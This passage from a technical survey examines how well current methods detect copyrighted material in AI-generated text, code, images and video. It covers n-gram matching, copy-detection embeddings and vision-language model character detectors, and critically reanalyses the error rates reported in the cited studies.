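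The method requires access to the model's weights and someone to choose a subject to test, but it doesn't require the training data or the prompt behind a suspicious picture. On the four generators in the study, testing one subject took about 6 to 18 minutes without an optional statistical correction. That may suit an audit or a lawsuit, but it is far too slow for checking each picture before a user sees it.

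The researchers labelled 206 of the 429 subjects in the test set as infringed. Average AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 across the four generators, but results varied more within particular categories. AUC for faces was 0.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.70 on the newer SDXL, and AUC for buildings reached 0.95 on FLUX.1.

These figures mostly measure how well the method detects whether the model had trained on a subject, rather than whether an output legally infringes. Most "infringed" subjects came from known training data, and the non-infringed ones came from recent uploads. A licensed photograph or a painting long out of copyright could therefore count as infringed. The comparison may also be easier than many real disputes, because the examples include David Beckham on one side and an obscure recent subject on the other. A little-known painter whose work was in the training data would be a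 harder and more useful test.

The scores are also hard to interpret. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, infringed subjects averaged 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but other subjects averaged 0.55 and varied so widely that many must have scored close to 1. The method also rescales each score using the highest and lowest results in the same category, so a subject's score depends partly on what else the researchers tested.

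### Protected text and refusals

Research on text has instead tested whether a model recognizes protected material that someone shows it. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 50,000 pairs of requests and images of text from books, news articles, song lyrics and software documentation. They asked twelve vision-language models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. Some versions had no copyright notice, while others had the work's original notice or "All rights reserved", either in the image or in the accompanying text. The table gives average refusal rates over the four tasks.

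| Model | No notice | Original notice in text | Original notice in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 72.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.2% | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.7% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Eight open models | 2.5–7.3% | 2.5–9.8% | 2.6–8.0% |

These models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study also shows that a refusal rate is a poor measure of recognition. Without a notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of requests to repeat a text but only 8% of requests to paraphrase one. This difference probably arose because the model was trained to refuse the first kind of request and allow the second, not because it recognized the texts in only one task. Gemini 2.0 may likewise have recognized many of the lyrics it repeated.

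Xu and colleagues also built a guardrail that reads the text in the image and looks for a copyright notice. If there is none, it searches the web for the source and its copyright status, so it does not depend on the model recognizing the work. It warns the model if the request is risky. With the guardrail, average refusal rates when there was no notice rose from 0.6% to 61.6% for Gemini 2.0 and from 61.7% to 76.8% for GPT-4o. It caused no refusals in a small test on uncopyrighted material. Unlike the memorization signals, a web search can name the work.

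All of this concerns text that the user supplies. When a language model recites a book from its parameters, the closest equivalent to the prompt's influence is the probability the model assigns to each token. A service could watch for long runs of very probable tokens as the model writes, much as Cooper and colleagues did in their tests on books. But widely repeated text also produces such runs, and the service would still have to find out where a passage came from and whether anyone owns it.

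Some models both draw and read images, so researchers can ask them about their own pictures. Janus-Pro, one of the twelve, does both, but Xu and colleagues tested it only on other people's text. A direct test would have such a model draw from the words "videogame, plumber", then show it the picture in a new conversation without the prompt and ask who it shows. If the model could still see the prompt, it might answer correctly from the words alone.

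## How well can an output be matched against a collection of known works?

Comparing an output with a collection of known works can identify the copied work, which a generator's internal signals cannot do. Text is the simplest case because a computer can check directly whether two passages contain the same words in the same order.

### Text and code

A text detector can split every work in its gallery into overlapping sequences of *n* words and store them in an index. It then searches the index for each sequence of *n* words from the output. An output of 1,000 words contains 1,000 − *n* + 1 such sequences, or 951 if *n* is 50, and each lookup is very fast.

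Choosing *n*, the number of consecutive words that must match, is difficult. If *n* is 5, the detector will flag "at the end of the", which appears in countless books. A larger *n* avoids most stock phrases but makes copying easier to hide, because each changed word breaks every sequence that contains it. Changing every *n*th word leaves no match, so if *n* is 50, someone could copy a whole chapter undetected by changing 2% of its words.

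A more tolerant method measures how many short sequences two passages share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in the two passages, their overlap is

*J* = (number of sequences in both *A* and *B*) / (number in either)

Suppose *n* is 5 and a 100-word passage contains 96 distinct five-word sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, so *J* is 91/101, or 0.90. Replacing ten evenly spaced words lowers *J* to 46/146, or 0.32. A full paraphrase might score close to 0 even if it follows the original sentence by sentence.

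Programmers can rename variables without changing what their code does. For example, "total = price * quantity" and "cost = rate * hours" are the same calculation with different names. A detector can replace all names with placeholders before comparing the code, but it will also match many unrelated programs that multiply two numbers.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an optional filter for copied code. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and withholds the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. At that length, the filter can catch a short copied function, but it can also flag standard code that many programmers have written independently.

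Other tools show matches to the user instead of blocking them. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a language model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data, which contains trillions of tokens. The search takes seconds because the index is sorted, so each comparison halves the part left to search, and about 42 comparisons are enough to find a sequence among 4 trillion positions. To avoid showing stock phrases, the tool multiplies the relative frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words.

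A service can also block copying while the model is writing. Before adding each token, it checks whether that token would complete a stored sequence of *n* tokens and, if so, picks another. This guarantees that no stored sequence of that length appears in the output. But the model can change one token, return to the original for the next *n* − 1, and then change another. If *n* is 50, up to 98% of the tokens could still match the original, and a reader who knew the original would recognize it.

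### Copies of whole images

If someone resizes a photograph and changes its colours, the copy may have no pixel values in common with the original. One simple solution is a perceptual hash, a short code that describes an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large open collection of training images, describes a 64-bit version. A program shrinks the image to 32 by 32 grey pixels, calculates 64 numbers that capture its broad pattern, and records whether each is above or below their median. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ.

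These codes withstand compression and resizing but not flipping or heavy cropping. They also produce false matches between images with similar layouts. In *MONET*, pictures of a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, had codes that differed by only one bit.

Embeddings trained to find copies handle more kinds of editing. The best known is SSCD, which Pizzi, Roy and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They designed it for content moderation, where a moderator judges an image once and the system recognizes later uploads of it. They count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of the same statue are not copies.

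To train SSCD, the researchers made two altered versions of each image by cropping, blurring, recolouring, rotating or compressing it, or by adding text or emoji. The network learned to place versions of the same image close together. For versions *i* and *j* of one image, training reduces

loss = −log [ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ) ]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity divided by 0.05, and the sum runs over all other images in the batch, including *j*. Suppose the batch contains one true copy with a similarity of 0.8 and one unrelated image with 0.6. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16 and 12, so the fraction is e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e¹²), or about 98%, and the loss is close to 0. If the unrelated image also had a similarity of 0.8, the fraction would be 50% and training would lower that image's similarity.

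A second part of the training pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour unless the two show the same image. This spreads the embeddings evenly, which matters because the detector uses the same threshold for all images. If pictures of grass were crowded together, two unrelated ones would often score high enough to be flagged as copies.

This spreading improved copy detection but made the embeddings less useful for classifying images. Pizzi and colleagues wanted different pictures of dogs to be far apart, but a classifier should place them close together. SSCD should therefore place a new picture of Mario far from existing ones unless it reuses part of one.

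After training, the detector converts each work in the gallery into an embedding of 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, a million works take up about 2 gigabytes. The detector also converts each output into an embedding, finds the nearest works and reports those whose similarity is above the threshold. Checking every work is slow in very large galleries, so services can use approximate searches that skip most works but may miss the nearest one. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) addresses the same problem with a smaller network and shorter embeddings.

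Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on DISC2021, a collection of a million reference images and 50,000 test images, of which 10,000 were edited copies of a reference. They ranked all the matches by similarity, then averaged the precision (the share of matches that were correct) as they lowered the threshold to find more copies. A perfect detector would score 100. They built SSCD on SimCLR, a general image-recognition method included in the table below.

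| Detector | Score | Score after background correction |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| SSCD without spreading | 33.0 | 51.6 |
| SSCD with spreading | 50.4 | 64.5 |
| SSCD with more kinds of editing, trained on similar images | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Larger SSCD | 63.7 | 75.3 |

The background correction subtracts an image's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a separate set of unrelated images:

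corrected score = *s*(output, work) − *β* × average *s*(output, background neighbours)

Here *s* is the plain cosine similarity and *β* sets the size of the correction. A picture that resembles many others needs a higher similarity to count as a match. Somepalli and colleagues generated 100,000 images from real users' prompts, compared them with about 400 million training images, and found that some high scores came only from simple textures. The correction probably helps with this problem, but it can also hide real copies of works that resemble the background images.

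### Choosing a threshold for images

SSCD's developers recommend a threshold of 0.75, which gave 90% precision on DISC2021. *MONET* used this threshold to remove duplicates and also inspected random pairs at different scores. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while those below were only related, such as different photographs of the same scene.

Somepalli and colleagues used a similarity cutoff of 0.5 in the study that found possible copying in 1.88% of Stable Diffusion's outputs. They set it lower because they were also looking for copied objects in otherwise new pictures. But the inspection in *MONET* suggests that many pairs between 0.5 and 0.75 are only related, so the 1.88% may include a good number of pictures with no copied content.

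One in five test images in DISC2021 was a copy. If only one output in a thousand were a copy and the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 90% to about 3%, by the formula given earlier. The estimate is rough because one image can match several works, but it suggests a service would need a higher threshold or a second check.

Pizzi and colleagues likewise say that precise matching often requires a second step, such as comparing small details of the two images. SSCD largely ignores text, so it can confuse images that consist mostly of words. It may also match different photographs of the same landmark. *MONET* gives two examples of false matches above the threshold. Two bar charts made from the same template scored 0.92, though their data were completely different, and two images with the same portrait but different quotations scored 0.91.

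The second pair also shows that whether a match is false depends on the purpose of the search. Someone removing duplicates might want to keep both quotations, but the photographer who took the portrait would probably want to know about both.

### Why small copied parts get low scores

A whole-image embedding can miss a copied logo or figure that fills only a small part of the output. Suppose, as a simplification, that an image's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its parts. If a share *q* of the output comes from a known work and the rest is unrelated, its similarity to that work is

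cos = *q* / √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

The similarity is 0.71 if half of the output is copied, 0.32 if a quarter is, and 0.11 if a tenth is. All three are below SSCD's recommended threshold. These figures assume a simple average, whereas SSCD gives strong features more weight and was trained partly on images that combined parts of two others, so its real scores will differ. But Pizzi and colleagues also found that SSCD has difficulty detecting small copied regions.

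*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) reports a controlled test using 100 stills, in which paired images were identical, shared half or a quarter of their patches, or were unrelated. Whole-image scores could detect broad resemblance but were less reliable for measuring how much of the image had been reused. The researchers also examined a detector that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 5, how similar people would find two images. Among pairs it rated 5, the researchers' own measure of reused visual material ranged from 0.04 to 0.93, so a generator can apparently produce a picture that closely resembles a famous still while reusing almost none of it.

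### Comparing content, style, structure and character

One alternative is to measure several kinds of similarity separately. In *MCID*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) distinguish between copying an image's content, style, structure and protected characters. Structure means the arrangement of shapes and lines. A painting of a woman with a cat could have the same structure as one of a man with a dog if the figures have the same outlines and positions. The team had already built a detector for structural copying in *Semantic to Structure* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), using synthetic training pairs because no suitable collection existed.

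The combined detector uses three models to score similarity in content, style and structure from 0 to 1. It then gives the scores and both images to a vision-language model, with instructions to report infringement if any one kind of similarity is strong enough. The vision-language model must also name any famous character the output resembles.

Accepting any one kind of similarity can catch copying that an overall score would average away. In one example in *MCID*, the detector flagged a generated image because its structure was very similar to the original's. But this approach also gives the detector more ways to be wrong. If each of the three scores wrongly flagged 1% of innocent pairs and the errors were independent, about 3% would get at least one wrong flag. The vision-language model could overrule some of these flags or add errors of its own.

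The detector's definition of infringement is also much broader than the legal one. Its instructions define infringement as a certain degree of similarity in one measured respect, which would include style alone. Copyright generally does not protect style, so a high style score should not count as infringement by itself.

The test set contains 59 image pairs that Huang and colleagues counted as infringing because experts scored them above 4.5, and 50 that they counted as innocent because the scores fell between 3 and 3.5. They deliberately chose innocent pairs with some resemblance, which makes the test harder and more useful than comparing random images. They report that their detector outperformed earlier methods. However, the set leaves out pairs scored from 3.5 to 4.5, where the experts were presumably least sure, so agreement with experts on this set would probably overstate agreement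 on a more typical set of disputed images. The set is also small, and each missed infringing pair lowers recall by 1.7 percentage points.

The detector relies most on the vision-language model when identifying characters. In one test pair, both images showed Snow White, but the content, style and structure scores were all fairly low. The detector succeeded only because the vision-language model recognized her. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle characters effectively on its own. A reference picture might therefore help very little with a less famous character.

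### Following a legal test

Another approach has vision-language models apply the abstraction–filtration–comparison test, which some American courts use to decide whether two works are substantially similar. Courts developed the test for computer programs. It first separates a work into levels, from its general idea to its specific expression, and then removes elements that copyright does not protect, such as ideas and standard features of a genre. Only the remaining elements are compared.

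An ordinary embedding would probably score two pictures of a knight fighting a dragon outside a castle as similar because they have the same subject. A model following the legal test should discard the knight, dragon and castle as standard fantasy elements, then compare details such as the armour's design and the composition. Several models can score the pair independently, then exchange reasons and revise their scores until the scores agree.

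This addresses a weakness of similarity scores, which do not distinguish protected features from unprotected ones. But filtering out the unprotected elements requires knowledge that the two pictures may not provide. A model cannot tell from the pixels whether an unusual helmet was the artist's invention or came from a medieval manuscript. Agreement between several models may also be weak evidence, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Researchers can compare the models' judgments with those of human raters, but ratings of visual similarity do not test whether the models filtered out the right elements.

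### Comparing selected regions

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, try to find copied parts by using the generator's attention, which links each region of a picture to words in the prompt. Their method passes the reference image through the same denoising steps as the output, so that it can compare the two at the same stage. It gives more weight to regions of the output that are strongly linked to the prompt, combines them into one embedding *g*, and compares this with the embedding *u*ⱼ of each patch of the reference:

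*S* = (1/*β*) log Σⱼ exp(*β* × cos(*g*, *u*ⱼ))

The larger *β* is, the more the score depends on the best-matching patch. A strong match with one part of the reference can therefore produce a high score even if the rest differs. The weighting should help when the prompt leads to the copied element, as "plumber" might lead to Mario. It may help much less with an unrequested logo in the background, because the prompt's words may have little connection to that region.

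Yin and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 examples from D-Rep, a collection in which people rated how closely generated images replicated existing ones. The researchers treated ratings above 4 as infringement. F1 in the table combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. LPIPS is designed to measure how different two images look to people.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
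|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.286 | 0.443 |
| LPIPS | 0.298 | 0.461 |
| SSCD | 0.431 | 0.501 |
| AMCR | 0.735 | 0.574 |

AMCR's accuracy is hardly better than that of a detector that never flags anything, even though its improvement looks large. Pixel distance's results are almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging every example if about 29% of examples were positive. With that mix, never flagging anything would give an accuracy of about 0.71. AMCR's accuracy and F1 together imply that it found roughly 60% of the positives and that slightly more than half of its flags were correct.

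The comparison with SSCD is not very informative. By the same arithmetic, SSCD must have flagged around 85% of the examples to get these results. At a sensible threshold, it would have flagged far fewer and might have had much higher accuracy, so AMCR's lead may come largely from the choice of threshold.

The researchers also report results on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, where AMCR had an accuracy of 0.593 and an F1 of 0.682. They do not explain how they decided which of these images were infringing. Some of the figures are impossible under the usual definitions. For example, the table gives pixel distance an accuracy of 0.307 and an F1 of 0.573, but F1 can be at most 0.47 at that accuracy. The D-Rep results are better evidence, and they show only modest agreement with human raters.

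AMCR also requires someone to supply the reference image. Yin and colleagues have in mind a rights holder who has found a suspicious picture and wants to compare it with a particular work. A guardrail that checks every output would first have to find the right work, perhaps with a search that uses less compute. If that search missed the work, the region comparison could not recover it.

### A near-perfect result on video

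Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026) report much better results in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*. They collected a gallery of 250 images, five for each of 50 copyrighted characters and other subjects, and used these images and the subjects' names to generate 250 videos. For comparison, they generated another 250 videos of 50 original fictional subjects from text prompts alone.

They trained a small network on the gallery to place pictures of the same subject close together. This differs from SSCD, which keeps different pictures of a subject apart, and suits characters better. The detector converts each frame of a video into an embedding *u*ₜ, averages the *T* frames and rescales the result to length 1:

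*v* = (1/*T*) Σ *u*ₜ / ‖(1/*T*) Σ *u*ₜ‖

It then finds the picture in the gallery that is closest to *v* and reports a match if the similarity is at least 0.77. The researchers chose this threshold using 40% of the videos. In the test they report, the detector flagged 138 of 139 copies and cleared all 112 other videos, for an accuracy of 250/251, or 99.6%. (The remaining 60% of the videos should have been 300, and the paper does not account for the other 49.)

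The result shows that the detector can usually recognize a video made from a picture in its gallery. This is useful in cases such as when a user uploads a film still and asks a service to animate it. But the two groups of videos differed in more than copying. For the copies, the researchers altered each gallery picture with SDXL and animated it with Stable Video Diffusion. They made the other videos with a different generator, Zeroscope, which received no picture. They describe the two groups as matched and made with the same pipeline, but the detector could have benefited from differences in sharpness, colour or motion between the generators.

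The comparison videos also differed in subject. They showed generic characters, so the detector never had to distinguish Mario from another moustached plumber in a red cap. Such a lookalike is a hard negative, a test item that resembles a protected subject but does not depict it. The 99.6% accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag lookalikes. Even for videos as easy as these, 112 correct results are compatible with a false positive rate of 2%.

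The test also did not include new depictions of the same characters. Every copied video began with a picture that was in the gallery and had been used to train the network. To test character recognition more fairly, the researchers could keep some pictures out of both the gallery and the training, generate videos from those, and check whether the detector still named the right character. They could also remove the difference between generators by animating pictures of unprotected lookalikes with the same models and settings they used for the copies.

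Averaging the frames can also miss a character who appears only briefly. If Mario were in a tenth of the frames and the others were unrelated, the formula for partly copied images would give a similarity of about 0.11, far below the threshold. Comparing each frame separately would avoid this but give every video hundreds of chances for a false match. Chowdhury and Tonmoy call their benchmark a controlled pilot and note that they have not tested common evasion methods such as cropping and changing colours.

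### Works outside the collection

None of these methods can match an output to a work that is missing from the gallery. GitHub's filter doesn't search private repositories, for example. A detector's overall recall is therefore

overall recall = share of copied works in the gallery × recall for those works

If the gallery contains 60% of the works that a generator copies, and the detector finds 95% of the copies of those works, its overall recall is 57%. A benchmark that has a reference picture for every copied work measures only the 95%.

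A complete collection is impossible because copyright usually arises when someone creates a work, without registration. Millions of drawings and photographs are protected even though no service has a copy of them. Famous characters and commercial film catalogues are much easier to add, so a collection will tend to protect large studios better than little-known artists.

Developers could use the generator's training set as the reference collection, which would cover most memorized works. But it would not contain a picture that a user uploaded for editing, and it would include a vast amount of licensed or public domain material. A vision-language model can recognize Snow White without a reference collection because it learned during training what she looks like.

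## How well do vision-language models spot copyrighted characters and logos?

A vision-language model can check a picture for thousands of characters with a single question. It usually answers in words instead of giving a similarity score, so engineers have no threshold to raise if it flags too many pictures by mistake. They can instead reword the question, show the model labelled examples or train it further. In published tests, some detectors' answers have matched people's almost as closely as people's answers match one another's, while other detectors have apparently done no better than flagging every picture.

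### Agreement with people

He and colleagues needed an automatic way to count how many of their 50 characters a generator would produce. They asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model released in 2023, whether an image contained any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. To check its answers, six of the researchers independently labelled 200 generated images covering 20 characters and treated the majority label as correct. GPT-4V matched the majority label on 82.5% of the images.

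Two judges who guessed at random would also agree on some images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4V's kappa of 0.65 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the images, since (0.825 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.65. Pairs of human labellers mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and GPT-4V scored slightly lower against individual people. On an evenly divided set of images, that range means two people disagree on about 10–20% of them. No detector can match everyone's judgment, because people differ on when a resemblance becomes a depiction.

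The researchers also tried questions that named the character to look for. The table shows how often each detector agreed with people, first on the 200 images and then on images of 50 more characters.

| Detector | Name withheld | Name given | Further characters, name withheld | Further characters, name given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.5% | 69% | 80% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 71% | 65.5% | 78% | 49.1% |
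| LLaVA-34B | 78% | 66.5% | not reported | not reported |

Every detector did worse at looking for one named character than at looking for any character, although the first task sounds easier. The name may act as a suggestion, so that a model asked about Mario flags any man with a moustache and a red cap. A service that passes the user's prompt to its output detector as context could therefore make the detector less accurate.

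The 82.5% slightly overstates GPT-4V's agreement with people because the researchers chose the best combination of model and question using the same 200 images. On the further characters, which are a cleaner test, agreement fell only to 80%, but kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.52. The second set was evidently less evenly divided, which raised chance agreement to about 58%.

Speed was another limitation. Each check took 3.8 seconds through OpenAI's service, while Playground v2.5 took 5.1 seconds to generate an image. Checking every output would have made users wait about three-quarters longer.

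### Lookalikes

A harder test uses pictures that resemble a character without depicting him. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested copyright notices, built such a test in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* It covers Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario, with 200 images of each. To make the lookalikes, they had a language model describe the character without naming him, then gave an image generator that description and the character's name as a negative prompt. A negative prompt reverses the guidance described earlier, so the generator steers away from the name at each step instead of toward it.

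This steering works well. People judged that 93.8% of pictures from the open generator SDXL resembled Superman without the negative prompt, and 6.4% did with it. The steered pictures still showed much of what the description asked for, such as a muscular man in a cape. The researchers then had ten people who knew the characters vote on whether each of 50 hard-to-classify images resembled its target.

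Researchers tested seven vision-language models, with and without labelled examples. If a share π of the images depict the character, a detector that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of π. Claude 3.5 also had a recall of 1 for every character, and its precision without examples was almost equal to π, so without examples it was flagging nearly every image.

| Character | Precision from flagging everything | Claude 3.5, no examples | Claude 3.5, with examples |
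|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Batman | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Iron Man | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Superman | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Mario | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Claude 3.5 apparently flagged nearly every picture, including lookalikes, so its perfect recall required no ability to tell Batman from another masked man in a cape.

This reading is somewhat uncertain because the paper defines the figures in the second column as "the proportion between positive samples and negative samples", which could also mean positives divided by negatives. Some of the other results fit that second definition better. For example, GPT-4o has a reported precision of 0.37 on Batman with a recall of 1, but a detector that finds every positive cannot have a precision below the share of positives, which would be 0.51 under the first reading. Under the second, Claude 3.5 would have wrongly flagged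 about 36–58% of the lookalikes, depending on the character. The close match for all five characters and the paper's description of the set as balanced favour the first reading. Under either reading, Claude 3.5 flagged far too many lookalikes.

Labelled examples helped with some characters but made almost no difference for Iron Man. On the first reading, 82 of the 200 Spider-Man images were positive, so a precision of 0.56 means that Claude 3.5 flagged about 146 images and wrongly flagged about 64 of the 118 lookalikes. The examples therefore reduced its false positive rate for Spider-Man from nearly 100% to about 55%.

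The models and the human voters may also have answered different questions. The researchers asked the models, without giving them examples, whether an image had copyright issues, while the voters judged whether it resembled a particular character. A cautious model could recognize that a picture shows someone other than Batman and still warn about copyright. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so these results are mainly useful as a warning about interpreting high recall.

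### Fourteen open models on a larger test

Hoag and colleagues ran a much larger comparison to choose the detector for their study of generators. They tested fourteen open vision-language models, ranging from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, on 14,809 images. About 60% of the images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the rest from a web search. Human labellers confirmed that 6,885 of the images showed the intended celebrity, character or logo.

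The best detector was Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which had an F1 of 71.3% and an accuracy of 67.7%. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, yet it matched or beat the 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. Within each family, larger models were generally better, but the gains shrank as size increased.

The two scores are enough to work out the detector's error rates. Let *TP* be the number of correct flags and *FP* the number of wrong ones. The set has 7,924 negatives, so the accuracy and F1 give

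*TP* + (7,924 − *FP*) = 0.677 × 14,809

2*TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + 6,885) = 0.713

The solution is about 5,940 correct flags and 3,840 wrong ones.

| | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector | 86% | 61% | 48% | 71% | 68% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 46% | 100% | 63% | 46% |

The best detector's F1 is only eight points higher than flagging every image would score. The weakest of the fourteen models, which has 3 billion parameters, falls below that baseline with an F1 of 57.8%. F1 scores from different test sets are not comparable. Hoag and colleagues call their detector a substantial step up from earlier models, but Claude 3.5 had an F1 of 78% on the Mario pictures while apparently flagging nearly all of them.

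### Is the false positive rate really 48%?

The 48% is probably too high because the labellers checked whether each image contained its intended subject, while the detector was tested on whether the image contained any recognizable character, celebrity or logo. Suppose a web search for a minor video game character returned a picture of Mario. The labellers would mark the image as a negative, so correctly identifying Mario would count as a false positive.

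Hoag and colleagues do not say how many false positives arose this way, but the effect could be large. If a quarter of the negatives contained some other recognizable subject, and the detector flagged 86% of those, about 1,710 of the 3,840 flags counted as wrong would be correct. The false positive rate on the remaining negatives would be about 36%.

The detector's later results also suggest that it wrongly flags far fewer than 48% of ordinary pictures of people. When the open generator FLUX.1-dev drew pictures from descriptions of celebrities, it refused none of the prompts, and the detector flagged only 1–4% of the pictures. These pictures presumably showed generic faces, though, so we can't infer from them how the detector treats a near-copy of Batman.

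Other features of the test made it harder than everyday use. Many negatives were failed attempts by Stable Diffusion to draw the requested subject, and some probably came close. The wording of the question also encouraged the model to flag images, because partial, stylized and altered depictions all counted. A landscape or a bowl of fruit should cause far fewer errors, so the 48% does not apply to everything a service generates.

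A test can avoid the mismatch by fixing a list of subjects in advance. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on guardrails for image generators, uses five controlled characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. Other copyrighted characters count as harmless in its data, which also include harmless cases that look similar to a controlled character. A fixed list gives a detector one clear task, but a service still has to decide which subjects to include.

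### Names and logos

When Hoag and colleagues' detector correctly flagged an image with a single subject, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time. If the same share held for all the positives, it would have found and correctly named about 77% of them. A name makes a flag much more useful because a reviewer can compare the picture with official images of that character, and a service can check whether it has a licence from the owner.

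Even a character's correct name may not be specific enough to determine whether an image shows a protected design. He and colleagues point out that the earliest version of Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the United States, while the modern design is still protected. To allow the early version and block the modern one, a service would need a detector that could tell them apart.

Logos are the least documented category. Neither of the two character studies included them, and Hoag and colleagues tested logos together with characters and celebrities without reporting separate detection scores. Their detector could name only one subject per image, chosen by size, then by how central it is, then by fame. For a picture of Batman with a small Nike logo on his boot, the expected answer would be Batman. One name is enough to count pictures with any recognizable subject, but a service licensed to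 use Batman would also need to know about the logo.

A vision-language model may have an advantage with logos that contain words, because it can read the text. A small logo in the background is likely to be harder to spot, as it is for the whole-image embeddings discussed earlier. No published error rates seem to show how much either effect matters.

### Searching for a better question

The wording of the question affects the answers, so in *COPYLENS*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for better wording. They generated more than 7,000 images of over 100 popular characters and collected human judgments of whether each image was likely to infringe. Their prompts either named the character or only described it. They also used negative prompts to exclude the character's name or typical features, so the set should include some lookalikes.

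The search begins with the question He and colleagues used. In each round, a language model receives the four best questions so far, with their scores, and writes a new one. A vision-language model then uses that question to judge a set of labelled images, and the question's score is the kappa between the model's answers and the majority human answers. At first the language model can rewrite the question freely. Later it can change at most 80 tokens, and then at most 50, so the search refines a good question instead of starting again.

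Neither model's parameters change, so a developer could use the method with a commercial model that is available only through an online service. Papernotes' *COPYLENS*, a summary of the paper, says that the search usually settles within 15 rounds, or about 40 minutes. It gives these averages over images from three generators, all with the same detector, Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Detector | Kappa | Accuracy | False positive rate |
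|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.58 | 86% | 13% |
| Tuned question | 0.62 | 88% | 9% |
| Original question, model trained further | 0.54 | 83% | 21% |

The tuned question is only slightly better. The paper reports an improvement of 5–10% over recent methods. In these averages, kappa rises by 7% of its original value, while accuracy rises by only two percentage points. The tuned question also produces almost a third fewer false positives, which is more useful. But if one output in a thousand showed a protected character, then even with a false positive rate of 9%, at most about one flag in 90 would be correct.

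These averages are only a rough guide. According to the same summary, the tuned question had an F1 of 0.86. A single set of images with that F1 and the table's accuracy and false positive rate would have a kappa of about 0.75, not the reported 0.62. Averaging may have hidden large differences between generators or characters.

Jin and colleagues believe the tuned questions help the detector capture a character's overall appearance instead of superficial features such as colour. Little in the questions' wording supports this. One of the best only asks the model to detect any copyrighted characters, specifies the format of the answer and ends "Ensure a clear, binary output." It includes nothing about lookalikes or how similar a picture has to be. Much of the gain may therefore come from clearer answers or from the model answering yes less readily.

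The poor result for further training is not strong evidence against training in general, because the researchers trained the model to name the character, not to judge whether a picture came close enough to count. Xu, Wang and colleagues had suggested training on the hard negatives that a model gets wrong, which would address the problem more directly, but none of these studies tested it.

All the detectors described here are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of those models. Newer models can probably recognize more characters and see finer details, but it is unknown whether they are also better at rejecting lookalikes. Even if they are, human labellers would still disagree with each other.

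### How a few features trigger a match

Conspicuous features seem to cause many of the false positives. Xu, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about pictures it had wrongly flagged. It cited the hat, moustache, overalls and gloves in a picture flagged as Mario, and the red and gold armour in one flagged as Iron Man. A picture wrongly flagged as Spider-Man showed a figure in a web-slinging pose. People had judged that none of these pictures resembled the character closely enough overall.

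These explanations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers asked the model for "a plausible reason" to identify the image as a violation. That wording encourages a justification whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A better test would change one feature at a time, for example by removing the moustache, recolouring the cap or replacing the overalls, and measure how often the answer changed.

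Such features are a poor guide because the researchers made the lookalikes from descriptions of the real characters. A moustache and red cap should therefore appear in many false Marios as well as in the real ones, and a detector that relied on those features alone would flag both. To reject the lookalikes, it would have to use details that differ, such as the letter on the cap or the shape of the face.

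Relying on obvious features works well on most existing pictures, because a moustached man in a red cap and blue overalls usually is Mario. Training on such pictures therefore does little to teach a model finer distinctions. Obvious features become unreliable when an image generator produces many characters that resemble Mario but aren't him, which happens when a service tries to steer its generator away from Mario. A guardrail that reduces infringement this way can make the remaining pictures harder for the detector to judge.

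The background does not seem to be the main problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues used an image-segmentation model to cut out each character before showing it to a detector, and reported only a marginal improvement.

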